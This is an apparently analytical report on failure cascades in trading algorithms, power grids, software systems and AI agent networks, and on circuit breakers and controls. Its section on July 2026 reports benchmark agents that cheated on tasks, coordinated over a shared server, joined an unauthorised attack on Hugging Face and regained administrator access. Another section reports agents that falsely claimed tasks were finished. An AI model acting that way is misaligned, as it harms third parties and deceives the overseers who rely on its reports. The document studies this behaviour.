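Operators can find errors that models share before agents depend on those models. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error, which the operator can detect without knowing the right answer. The test misses cases in which both models answer both questions incorrectly.

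When agents give wrong answers, the most direct test is to correct the false inputs and rerun each agent several times, to allow for randomness. An agent that now succeeds probably failed because of its false input. If it still fails but a different model succeeds with the same corrected input, the fault is more likely in the first model. Both kinds of failure can occur in one incident, and counting them separately would show how much of the damage better isolation between agents could have prevented.

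## What deployed agents and trading algorithms have shown

Trading algorithms are the best-documented case of automated agents failing together outside an experiment. They were reacting to one another at high speed long before language models could act as agents, although they do so through prices rather than messages. Regulators can obtain a record of every order.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

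On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* is the official account by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It begins with a mutual fund company starting a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

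High-frequency traders, whose programs often hold a position for only seconds, bought many of these contracts and then began reselling them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them back and forth among themselves, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. All this trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If each contract it sold led to k contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would then sell another 0.09k contracts. The branching ratio is therefore 0.09k, which reaches 1 when k is about 11.

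The fall then spread from futures to shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far, which left few buyers. The Iberian power plants similarly raised the voltage further when they disconnected to protect themselves. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before, some at a cent or less. A five-second trading halt at 2:45:28 stopped the fall in the futures market, and most share prices had recovered by about 3 pm.

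Failure therefore passed between algorithms, and from one market to another. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. That pattern was harmless on ordinary days, but it helped spread the fall once the selling was heavy enough. The original trigger is less certain. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. The official report on the crash had not mentioned him.

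### Thousands of smaller crashes

*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) counted 18,520 much smaller events in US shares between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. In each, a share's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A power law fitted the sizes of the slower events well, but the fit worsened when crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds or upward spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds were included. People become too slow to react at roughly these durations. The paper suggests that crowds of algorithms with similar strategies were responding to the same signals.

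*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes mini flash crashes to single orders. US rules let a trader send an "intermarket sweep order", which can take successive offers on one exchange at worse and worse prices without waiting for better prices elsewhere. One such order can move a price ten times in a row without any other algorithm reacting. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that high-frequency traders on average dampened sudden moves in a single share by trading against them. When several shares moved at once, however, they tended to add to the pressure on prices.

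Most of the 18,520 events may therefore have involved no spread between algorithms, and they ended within seconds without anyone stepping in. With this many events, researchers could describe the sizes precisely and still disagree about whether one algorithm's action had caused another's.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared server that supplied software packages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the break-in before either company knew whose agents were responsible. It reported access to some internal datasets and credentials,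 but no tampering with public models. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of how the agents influenced one another. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and about 1,300 agent transcripts. They relied on AI agents to read most of this material, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

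Part of the failure had a common cause. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs had no solution by the permitted method, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The package server was one of the few things they could all reach. About 95% of the agents involved were also copies of the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Many of them would probably have misbehaved even without any messages.

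But the messages clearly mattered too. Three hours after the first post on the main message board, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. Only 23 more agents joined in the next three hours, but the number of agents rose again when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Early on 11 July, one agent showed that it could extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another repeated the method and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

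This is the clearest known case of harmful behaviour spreading among AI agents outside an experiment designed to study such spread, although it happened in a test with some safeguards switched off. Most agents found the board on the shared server and read the same posts, so a single discovery could reach hundreds of them directly, and the behaviour did not spread in a long chain. Influence was also uneven. One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

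The agents' own coordination did not halt the attack, although some agents lost interest when it revealed little about how their tasks were scored. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many runs ended at once, including those of the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the runs, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 20 July, a day after an alert about other activity by its agents.

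In early July, before the attack, OpenAI had erased an earlier message board as a side effect of repairing the server. In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents had been leaving one another notes on the server since May, and that their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. Investigators found signs of an administrator-level break-in, so OpenAI fixed several weaknesses and switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the old messages. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board at the time. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents were communicating by another method. The research model had been in training while an earlier board existed, so it may have kept the habit of looking for one after the board was erased.

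The effects also outlasted the agents that produced them. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. A log that only linked agents running at the same time would not have shown this connection.

We can't estimate the branching ratio from this episode. If one agent starts a cascade that reaches 1,200 agents, each of the other 1,199 has at most one recruiter, so the average participant recruits about one other agent whatever the underlying ratio was. We would also need data on the attempts at contact that failed. At least one other board in this run, about five hours older, was used much less, and agents may have tried many other ways of making contact without success.

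### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, has far more agents than OpenAI's test, and they interact in public. But many of them do very little. De Marzo and colleagues counted 184,909 active agents in the first eight months, about 12% of the 1.5 million registered accounts. In a three-week sample, Yee and Koh placed 93.5% of agents in a low-activity group. De Marzo and colleagues also cite the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the registered accounts.

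Activity and attention on the network are very unequal. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) estimates a power-law exponent of 1.70 for activity per agent. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports exponents from 1.95 to 2.83 for the number of connections, but cautions against claiming a pure power law because its goodness-of-fit values are close to zero. These distributions count posts and links whether or not anything went wrong, so their heavy tails are not evidence that failures are heavy-tailed.

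Studies of mood are more relevant to the question, because hostility can pass from one agent to another. *MoltNet* (2026) found that early hostile posts made conflict in later replies more likely, but agents usually withdrew from a quarrel instead of escalating it. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben Chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments and found that negative posts attracted many more replies than others. Most of those replies were neutral, however, and the study found little evidence that negativity spread from one day to the next. Negative mood therefore seems to spread a short way within a discussion and then fade, as in a branching process below its critical point. A false figure could spread differently, because an agent can repeat it in a neutral tone.

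Yee and Koh's two analyses give conflicting results on repeated exposure. In their main model, the chance that an agent adopts a phrase rises from under 1% with no exposure to about 9% after ten exposures and 22% after 20. In the second analysis, each further exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, possibly because agents inclined to use a phrase adopt it early, so those that have seen it many times without using it are the reluctant ones. Neither analysis separates this from the effect of the exposures themselves.

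### Smaller deployments and later outages

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a virtual computer. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Four of the agents shared one chat server and two shared another, and people initiated most of their actions. The 11 case studies include unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. The paper also describes some attempts that failed, including malicious instructions broadcast to the agents. With at most four agents on a server, the study was too small to show how far failures would have spread.

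In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its computer showed otherwise. One agent disabled its email program to protect a secret without properly checking whether the secret was gone. A company that counts failures from its agents' reports would miss such cases, and another agent that relied on such a report would start from a false premise.

Later incidents have attracted more attention but provide less evidence. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine technology failures between 12 and 17 November 2026, at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Anthropic and the US aviation regulator. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes them as probably unconnected, and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government saw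 no sign of a link. An analyst who grouped failures by time could easily have counted them as one cascade.

The outages may have had an indirect common cause. AI tools are finding many security flaws, and companies are hurrying to install fixes, which can themselves break things. Bank executives and the National Security Agency told Congress that this was behind the outages, but Hochstein found reports explicitly mentioning such a fix only for the agency's own outage. None of these accounts describes one AI agent's failure causing another's.

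In August, Hochstein (2026) had predicted a different kind of outage in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, in which AI agents try to repair a fault, make it worse and keep trying while people struggle to understand what is happening. This is a plausible route to a cascade, since each failed repair could trigger the next, but it remains a forecast.

### Why incident records cannot yet give an exponent

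*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful early classification of failures in agent networks, but it does not identify which failures caused others. Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected over 1,600 records of agent networks working on benchmark tasks in seven software frameworks. They derived 14 types of failure from a close reading of about 150 records and used a language model to label the larger set. Roughly a third of the failures involved misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's input. Because the labels don't include causes, a record with three labels could contain a cascade of three failures or three unrelated mistakes.

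Incidents in real use are also hard to compare in size. The July 2026 episode alone has many possible sizes:

| Unit | Size |
|---|---|
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | about 700 |
| Messages and files on the board | over 70,000 |
| Recorded events in Hugging Face's log of the attack | over 17,000 |
| Hugging Face data-processing workers that ran the agents' code | 41 |
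| Private Hugging Face code repositories downloaded | 4 |

The flash crash can be measured in just as many units, from the fall in the index to the number of abnormal trades, and none of them matches the earlier ones. Even when all incidents are measured in the same unit, a single large one can dominate a small collection. Suppose nine incidents that each involved at least three agents give an estimated exponent of 2.2. Adding one incident with 700 agents lowers the estimate to 1.77, which would imply an infinite mean.

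Reporting is also selective, which can bias the measured exponent. If the chance that an incident of size x becomes public is proportional to x^γ, a true exponent of α appears as α − γ. For example, if an incident ten times as large is twice as likely to become public, γ is about 0.3 and a true exponent of 2.5 appears as 2.2. The published incidents would still follow a power law, so neither the standard test nor a larger sample would reveal the bias.

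The July episode shows that incidents can be publicized unevenly. OpenAI described the May notes and the 4 July outage in detail only after the much larger attack on Hugging Face had become public. In its July statement, OpenAI also mentioned a few accounts that models had accessed in other evaluations, but gave almost no detail. Companies might have reasons to hide their largest incidents too. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their investigation could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

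Nobody knows how many agent networks are running, how large they are or how often they work without trouble. Without this information, it is hard to estimate the failure rate or to interpret a heavy tail in the sizes of incidents. In five of the six frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, a planted error reached every agent. If real failures did the same, each incident would be as large as the network it occurred in, and a heavy tail would show only that a few companies run very large networks. To detect this, an analyst would need the sizes of both the networks that failed and those that did not.

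Even with perfect reporting, there are too few incidents. Rearranging the formula for the exponent's standard error gives the number of incidents needed above the lower cutoff:

n = ((α − 1) / standard error)²

The table is based on an assumed true exponent of 2.2. The first two rows are based on an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column is calculated as if 28% of incidents exceed the cutoff, as in the blackout data that Clauset and colleagues analysed.

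| Aim | Incidents above the cutoff | Incidents in total |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the exponent from 1.5, the value for a critical branching process | 23 | about 80 |
| Tell it from 2, at or below which the mean is infinite | 280 | about 1,000 |
| Estimate it to within 0.1, with 95% confidence | 550 | about 2,000 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that the incidents are independent, the cutoff is known and the tail really is a power law. The formula gives Yee and Koh's interval for phrases on Moltbook, 2.54 to 2.60, if all 10,323 cascades are independent. But a five-word phrase contains four two-word phrases, so one widely copied sentence can produce several cascades, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

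Harmful behaviour is known to have passed between AI agents in only two of these cases, OpenAI's test and *Agents of Chaos*. Collecting 2,000 well-documented incidents would take more than 160 years if one became public every month, and five and a half years if one became public every day. Even in the shorter period, developers would replace the underlying models several times.

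## Circuit breakers in markets, power grids and software

During the flash crash of 2010, a five-second trading halt stopped the fall in the US futures market. The halt was a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts, slows or disconnects part of a system when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Grid operators and software engineers also use circuit breakers. Results are mixed, because a circuit breaker can also speed up a cascade or move it elsewhere. Its effect depends largely on what triggers it, how much of the system it stops, how quickly it acts and how the system restarts.

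### Halting a whole market

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 22.6% in one day. They first used them on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped at 2:36 pm, when the index was down 4.5%, and resumed at 3:06 pm. By 3:30 pm the index had reached the second limit, which closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and financial firms, gives the consensus view that the limits were too low and too close together, and may have added to the selling. In 1998 the exchanges raised the first limit to 10%. The 2010 flash crash took the index down about 9% without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the first limit to 7%.

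South Korea has a market-wide trading halt (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026) and a narrower "sidecar" that stops only automated program trading. *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes what triggers the sidecar.

| Rule | Trigger | What stops | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | All shares and share options | Auctions after 15 minutes, or the next day after a 20% fall |
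| South Korean market-wide halt | Main index falls 8%, 15% or 20% | All shares | A 10-minute auction after 20 minutes, or the next day after a 20% fall |
| South Korean sidecar | Index futures fall 5% | Program trading | After 5 minutes |
| Chinese market-wide halt, January 2016 | Main index moves 5% or 7% | Shares and derivatives | After 15 minutes, or the next day after a 7% move |
| US price band | One security's price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average | That security | After 5 minutes |

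The US trading halts of March 2020 worked smoothly. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in a ten-day period, and each time trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities. Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, and price swings soon shrank to what was normal for that turbulent spring. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, many of its members run the exchanges that impose the halts, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those days without them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts also attracted buyers for the shares that had fallen most.

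On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, with losses of between 8% and 12.2% at the worst point. In South Korea, the main index recovered part of its loss after a halt on 9 March 2026, according to The Financial News (2026). But DSIJ's *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes* reports that after a halt in June the index kept falling, to nearly 10% below the previous close. A halt gives people time to find information and buyers, but it doesn't remove their reasons for selling.

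South Korea's halts have also become routine, which can happen when a limit that suits a calm market is too tight for a volatile one. By June, five of the 11 halts in the main market's history had come in 2026, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that on 6 November the exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year.

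China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. On the first, 4 January 2016, trading stopped at 1:12 pm after a 5% fall. The market closed for the day at 1:33 pm, six minutes after trading had resumed, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* On 7 January trading stopped at about 9:42 am, and the market closed for the day at around 10 am, about three minutes after trading had resumed. The regulator withdrew the rule that night. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer.

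### The magnet effect

Traders have long suspected that an approaching halt speeds up selling, which they call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which this happens without panic. The more optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares. They couldn't sell if bad news arrived during a halt, and a large loss could ruin them, so they reduce their holdings before it begins. They have to sell to pessimists, who will pay only a lower price. As the index approaches the limit that triggers a halt, prices therefore fall further and swing more widely, which makes the halt more likely.

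A modest increase in volatility can make the index much more likely to reach the limit. Suppose the index is 2 percentage points above the limit and moves randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point over the next hour. The chance that it reaches the limit within the hour is about 5%. If fear of the halt raises the standard deviation to 1.5 points, the chance is 18%.

Chen and his co-authors tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a limit, and volatility rose faster the closer it got. These results fit the model, but volatility usually rises when markets fall, whether or not a halt is near. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied individual shares approaching their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of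 the ceiling was six times stronger when the whole market was within 3% of its limit. The study covered only a small group of shares.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined nine market-wide halts in six countries in March 2020. In most of them, trading volume fell and the market became steadier as the limit approached. The US working group also rejected a magnet effect at 7% and 13%. It argued that the 7% limit did not draw the index toward it, because the index kept falling after each halt. It also noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and then turned back.

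The working group's argument is weak. Investors may have sold more before a halt even if prices fell further after it. Between the introduction of price bands and the report, the index fell by 6% on only five days, and on four of those days the fall reached 7%. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so investors had little time to react to an approaching limit.

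A magnet effect seems more likely in China, where the second limit was only 2 percentage points beyond the first and reaching it closed the market for the rest of the day. In Chen and colleagues' model, a longer halt is riskier for anyone stuck holding shares. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts increased volatility and delayed price adjustment, although two days of trading are too few to determine how much of the fall the rule caused.

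In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen advises setting limits in proportion to a market's usual volatility and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as price falls. Before the March 2020 halts, for example, Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a related conclusion from a mathematical model, in which a halt triggered by volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered by a price level.

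The magnet effect depends on participants who know a halt is coming and would lose by being caught in it. AI agents, unlike power lines, could anticipate a halt if they can see how close they are to a limit.

### Stopping one component at a time

A narrower halt leaves the rest of the system running, but the rest may depend on the part that stopped. After the flash crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares for five minutes when their prices moved sharply. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that prevents trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading in a security only if its price stays at the edge of the band.

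On 24 August 2015, these price bands caused 1,278 trading halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts involved 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many stocks but trade like a single stock. Those 327 products averaged about three halts each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none. According to the ICI, the trade association for investment funds, some halts came within a minute of trading resuming.

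Traders normally value such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards against disorderly openings delayed the start of trading in nearly half of those shares. Traders could no longer tell what many funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell fast enough to trigger the price bands. Pausing a fund for five minutes could not help much if the shares it held still had no reliable prices.

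But missing prices don't explain everything, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung sharply, although its shares trade on a different exchange. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts to a surge in trading and a shortage of buyers and sellers willing to quote prices. Funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to be halted, which suggests that a shock to the whole market caused many of the halts, rather than trouble spreading from fund to fund.

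Power grids have used component-level circuit breakers for over a century. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and triggers a switch to disconnect the line if the readings look dangerous. This usually takes about a tenth of a second, too fast for a person to intervene. Relays make failures much easier to repair, because without them a short circuit could destroy a transformer that takes months to replace. But disconnecting a line can start a cascade. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 300 MW and can each carry 400 MW. If a relay disconnects one, the other two have to carry 450 MW each, and their relays disconnect them too.

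A relay can also disconnect a healthy line because it is heavily loaded. Many relays divide voltage by current and disconnect the line if the result is low, which is a sign of a short circuit. If voltage falls by 10% and current doubles, the result drops to 45% of its usual value, and the relay may disconnect the line when its capacity is most needed. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected the Sammis–Star line for this reason, although there was no short circuit. The blackout then spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes.

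In both the fund market and the power grid, the rule used only local measurements, so it could not distinguish a problem in one component from a problem in everything around it. When the problem was in the surroundings, stopping the component made things worse for the others. A relay that could tell a short circuit from an overload would avoid some of these mistakes, and spare capacity elsewhere would reduce the harm from the rest.

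### Shedding load and splitting the grid

Automatic load shedding cuts off some customers when the frequency of the grid's alternating current falls too low. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency falls below its normal 50 Hz in Europe or 60 Hz in North America. If it falls too far, other generators disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid can collapse. In continental Europe, relays start to cut off customers at 49 Hz and cut off more at each lower threshold. If a region needs 10,000 MW and has only 9,000 MW, shedding a tenth of the demand restores the balance.

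A circuit breaker has to reduce whatever is driving the cascade. Load shedding did this in Europe on the evening of 4 November 2006, after overloads spread from a line in northern Germany and the continental grid split into three parts. The western part was short of about 9,000 MW, and relays cut off roughly 17,000 MW of demand to stop the frequency from falling. More than 15 million households lost power, but the western grid stayed up. Operators reconnected the three parts within 40 minutes and restored supplies within two hours. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, load shedding could not stop the cascade because high voltage was driving it.

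The split in 2006 was an accident, but operators can also divide a grid on purpose to keep a disturbance in one part from reaching the others. Engineers call this islanding. Each island needs enough generation for its own customers, so the best place to cut is where little power flows. A badly chosen cut creates a new shortage, as happened in the islands with very large cities in Nesti and colleagues' model.

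A few links between two networks can be safer than complete separation. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated sandpiles on two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three neighbours in its own network and, with probability p, one in the other. A node toppled when it held as many grains as it had neighbours. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of a given network fell by 70%. At higher values of p, the chance rose again.

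The first few links between the two networks help because they carry load away. In a separate network, each toppling causes one more on average, so the network is at its critical point. With p at 0.075, each toppling causes an average of 0.98 further topplings in its own network and 0.02 in the other, which usually absorbs the extra load. With many links, load can easily return to the network it left. Each new link also increases the load the two networks can hold, which can feed a bigger cascade.

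The best number of links between networks depends on which network's failures matter and what size of cascade is the concern. Small cascades within a network became more common as links increased. The largest cascades across both networks together also grew, mostly because of the extra sand. They did not grow significantly when Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links instead of adding new ones. The team also simulated a pair of networks in which nodes had three neighbours in one and four in the other. The first network was safest at a p of about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3, so no single value of p was best for both.

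Brummitt and colleagues' result applies only if sending load over a link removes it from the sender. Extra links between groups of agents could therefore help spread work during a rush, but they would not make an error smaller, because an agent that passes on an error still has it.

Preventing small failures can make large ones more frequent. Brummitt and colleagues cite simulations by Dobson, Carreras and co-authors in which measures against small blackouts had this effect. When operators prevent small blackouts, engineers reinforce the grid less often, and growing demand pushes it closer to its limits. Foresters similarly say that putting out every small fire leaves more wood to fuel a large one.

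Heavy tails make this trade-off important. Suppose a grid loses 5,000 MW a year in small blackouts and another 5,000 MW a year on average from one blackout of 50,000 MW every ten years. Halving the small ones saves 2,500 MW a year, but the saving disappears if the large blackout comes every six or seven years instead.

The result depends on the disputed theory that power grids organize themselves towards a critical point. No blackout record shows that preventing small blackouts has caused large ones. The result also assumes that engineers add capacity only after a blackout. If they also reinforced the grid each time they narrowly prevented one, they could have fewer small blackouts without losing the warning those blackouts provide.

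### Overload that outlasts its cause

In software, a circuit breaker is a small program that sits between a service and the programs that call it, for example between a payment service and an online shop's checkout page. The table shows typical settings.

| State | What happens to requests | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go through, and the breaker counts failures | It opens if half of the last 20 requests fail |
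| Open | The breaker refuses them immediately | It becomes half-open after 30 seconds |
| Half-open | The breaker lets a few through as a test | It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail |

The names follow electrical switches, so requests flow when the breaker is *closed*. While it is open, the checkout page can show an error or offer another way to pay, and the payment service gets time to recover. The half-open state limits the damage if the service is still broken. Stock exchanges handle restarts differently. They collect orders for several minutes and match them in an auction, so that trading doesn't resume on the basis of the first few panicked orders.

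A software circuit breaker can also turn a partial failure into a complete one. Suppose a database splits its customers' records evenly among ten parts, and one part fails. About 10% of requests then fail, so a breaker that opens at a failure rate of 5% would cut off all the customers, including the 90% whose records are fine. A separate breaker for each part would avoid this. Timing can also cause trouble. If 1,000 programs open their breakers together and all wait exactly 30 seconds, their test requests arrive together, so engineers usually add a random delay.

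Circuit breakers are necessary partly because programs automatically repeat failed requests. If 1% of requests fail at random, trying each one up to three times reduces the failure rate to one in a million. But retries can turn a small outage into a much larger one, as Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains. When a service is down, three attempts per request triple its load. If a request passes through three layers of software that each try three times, the last service can receive 27 requests instead of one.

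Retries can keep an overload going after its original cause has disappeared. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. Its examples come from a decade of running very large systems and include outages that lasted for hours. The root cause was often a feature engineers had added to make the system faster or more reliable. Brooker thinks the paper overstates how new the idea is, since control engineers and hospital planners have long dealt with similar problems.

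*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. When interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600, some requests fail, the callers repeat them, and the load climbs to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400, so the overload continues.

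A server that can handle 1,000 requests a second can fail with only 700 new callers a second if a long enough queue builds up. Suppose each caller gives up after one second and tries once more. If interference slows the server for five seconds, it leaves a queue of 500 requests, which the server clears in less than two seconds. If the interference lasts ten seconds, callers start retrying and the queue grows to about 3,000 requests. A new request then waits three seconds, by which time its caller has given up, so the server completes almost nothing in time even though it is working at full speed.

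Without other safeguards, this server would be safe only if its normal load were below 500 requests a second, because retries can double the load. Engineers would have to leave half its capacity unused. They have cheaper options:

| Safeguard | Effect on the server in the example |
|---|---|
| Limit retries to 10% of new requests | The load never exceeds 770, so the queue clears once capacity returns |
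| Refuse new requests when 500 are waiting | Nobody accepted waits more than 0.83 seconds, and about one caller in seven fails during the interference |
| Open a circuit breaker for 30 seconds | The queue clears in about 3 seconds, but every caller fails until the breaker starts to close |

The second of these is load shedding, as in a power grid. It keeps the damage roughly in proportion to the shortage, and no one has to decide when to restart. The circuit breaker is cruder but also works when the server is too overloaded even to refuse requests.

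An overload can also persist without retries when a cache loses its data. Many websites keep copies of popular data in a fast cache to reduce the load on the main database. Suppose a site gets 1,000 requests a second, the cache answers 900 of them, and the database can handle 300. If the cache restarts empty, all 1,000 requests go to the database, which answers too late for the results to reach the cache. The cache then stays empty, and the overload continues.

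Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures in public incident reports from companies of all sizes. They classified at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade as metastable. Public reports leave out most small incidents, so these numbers don't show how common such failures are. The AWS outage of October 2025 also outlasted its original cause.

According to Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), the usual safeguards stop most overloads, but rare combinations of conditions still get past them. Isaacs and colleagues propose combining mathematical models of queues with simulations and small test systems to find those conditions in advance. Engineers can also overload a copy of the real system for a few seconds, then for longer, and check each time whether it recovers by itself once the extra load is gone. In Huang and colleagues' example with a one-second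 time limit, a five-second test would not have revealed the problem.

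## Containing cascades among AI agents

There is much less evidence that circuit breakers work for AI agents than for markets and power grids. Researchers have tested a few controls in small experiments, including a rule that makes agents merge their work, a filter that checks claims before passing them on, and a detector for attacks that spread between agents. Controls that would act on agents belonging to many companies are mostly proposals.

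### Making agents merge their work

Venkatesh and Cui found that large cascades of activity contained many new subtasks and objections but few merges. Merges made up 19% of the events in a typical cascade and 8% in the largest 1%. Their control, deficit-triggered integration, follows all the work that descends from one starting claim and computes a deficit after each event:

Δ = a · t^b − M

Here t is the number of events since the last forced merge, and M is the number of merges, including that one. The constants a and b and the threshold come from earlier runs without the control. The threshold is the average deficit at the end of a cascade plus one standard deviation, calculated separately for each topology and kind of task. When Δ exceeds the threshold, the software merges the latest output from every active branch into one claim and sends it to the agents as shared context.

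Suppose a is 0.2, b is 1 and the threshold is 3. A cascade with no merges triggers the rule at its 16th event. A cascade whose agents merge their work at every fifth event never triggers it. The t in the first term counts events of every kind, although Venkatesh and Cui describe that term as pressure from contradictions. With no earlier merges, the rule therefore triggers a merge at the 16th event whether the agents have been arguing or progressing smoothly.

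The control raised task success by a relative 2.1% (question answering in a chain) to 12.3% (planning in densely connected networks), which would be about 1 to 6 percentage points at the main experiment's 48% success rate. If each combination of topology and task had about 3,500 runs with the control and 3,500 without, as the main experiment's size suggests, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. The smallest gain could then be due to chance, but the largest probably isn't. The distribution of cascade sizes kept its shape at intermediate sizes but began to fall off at a smaller size than without the control. Merging at fixed intervals cut off the tail at a still smaller size and distorted it.

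These results concern activity, so they don't show that fewer errors spread. A forced merge might spread an error further, because every agent working on the cascade receives the merged claim at once. An experimenter could test this by planting false claims and counting how many remain after a merge.

### Checking claims before passing them on

*From Spark to Fire* defends against false claims with a filter between the agents. The filter splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of where every earlier claim came from and whether anything has confirmed it. If a claim follows from confirmed ones, the filter passes it on. If it contradicts them, the filter returns the message, with the conflicting evidence, to the agent that wrote it for a rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, the filter drops the claim so that the work can continue.

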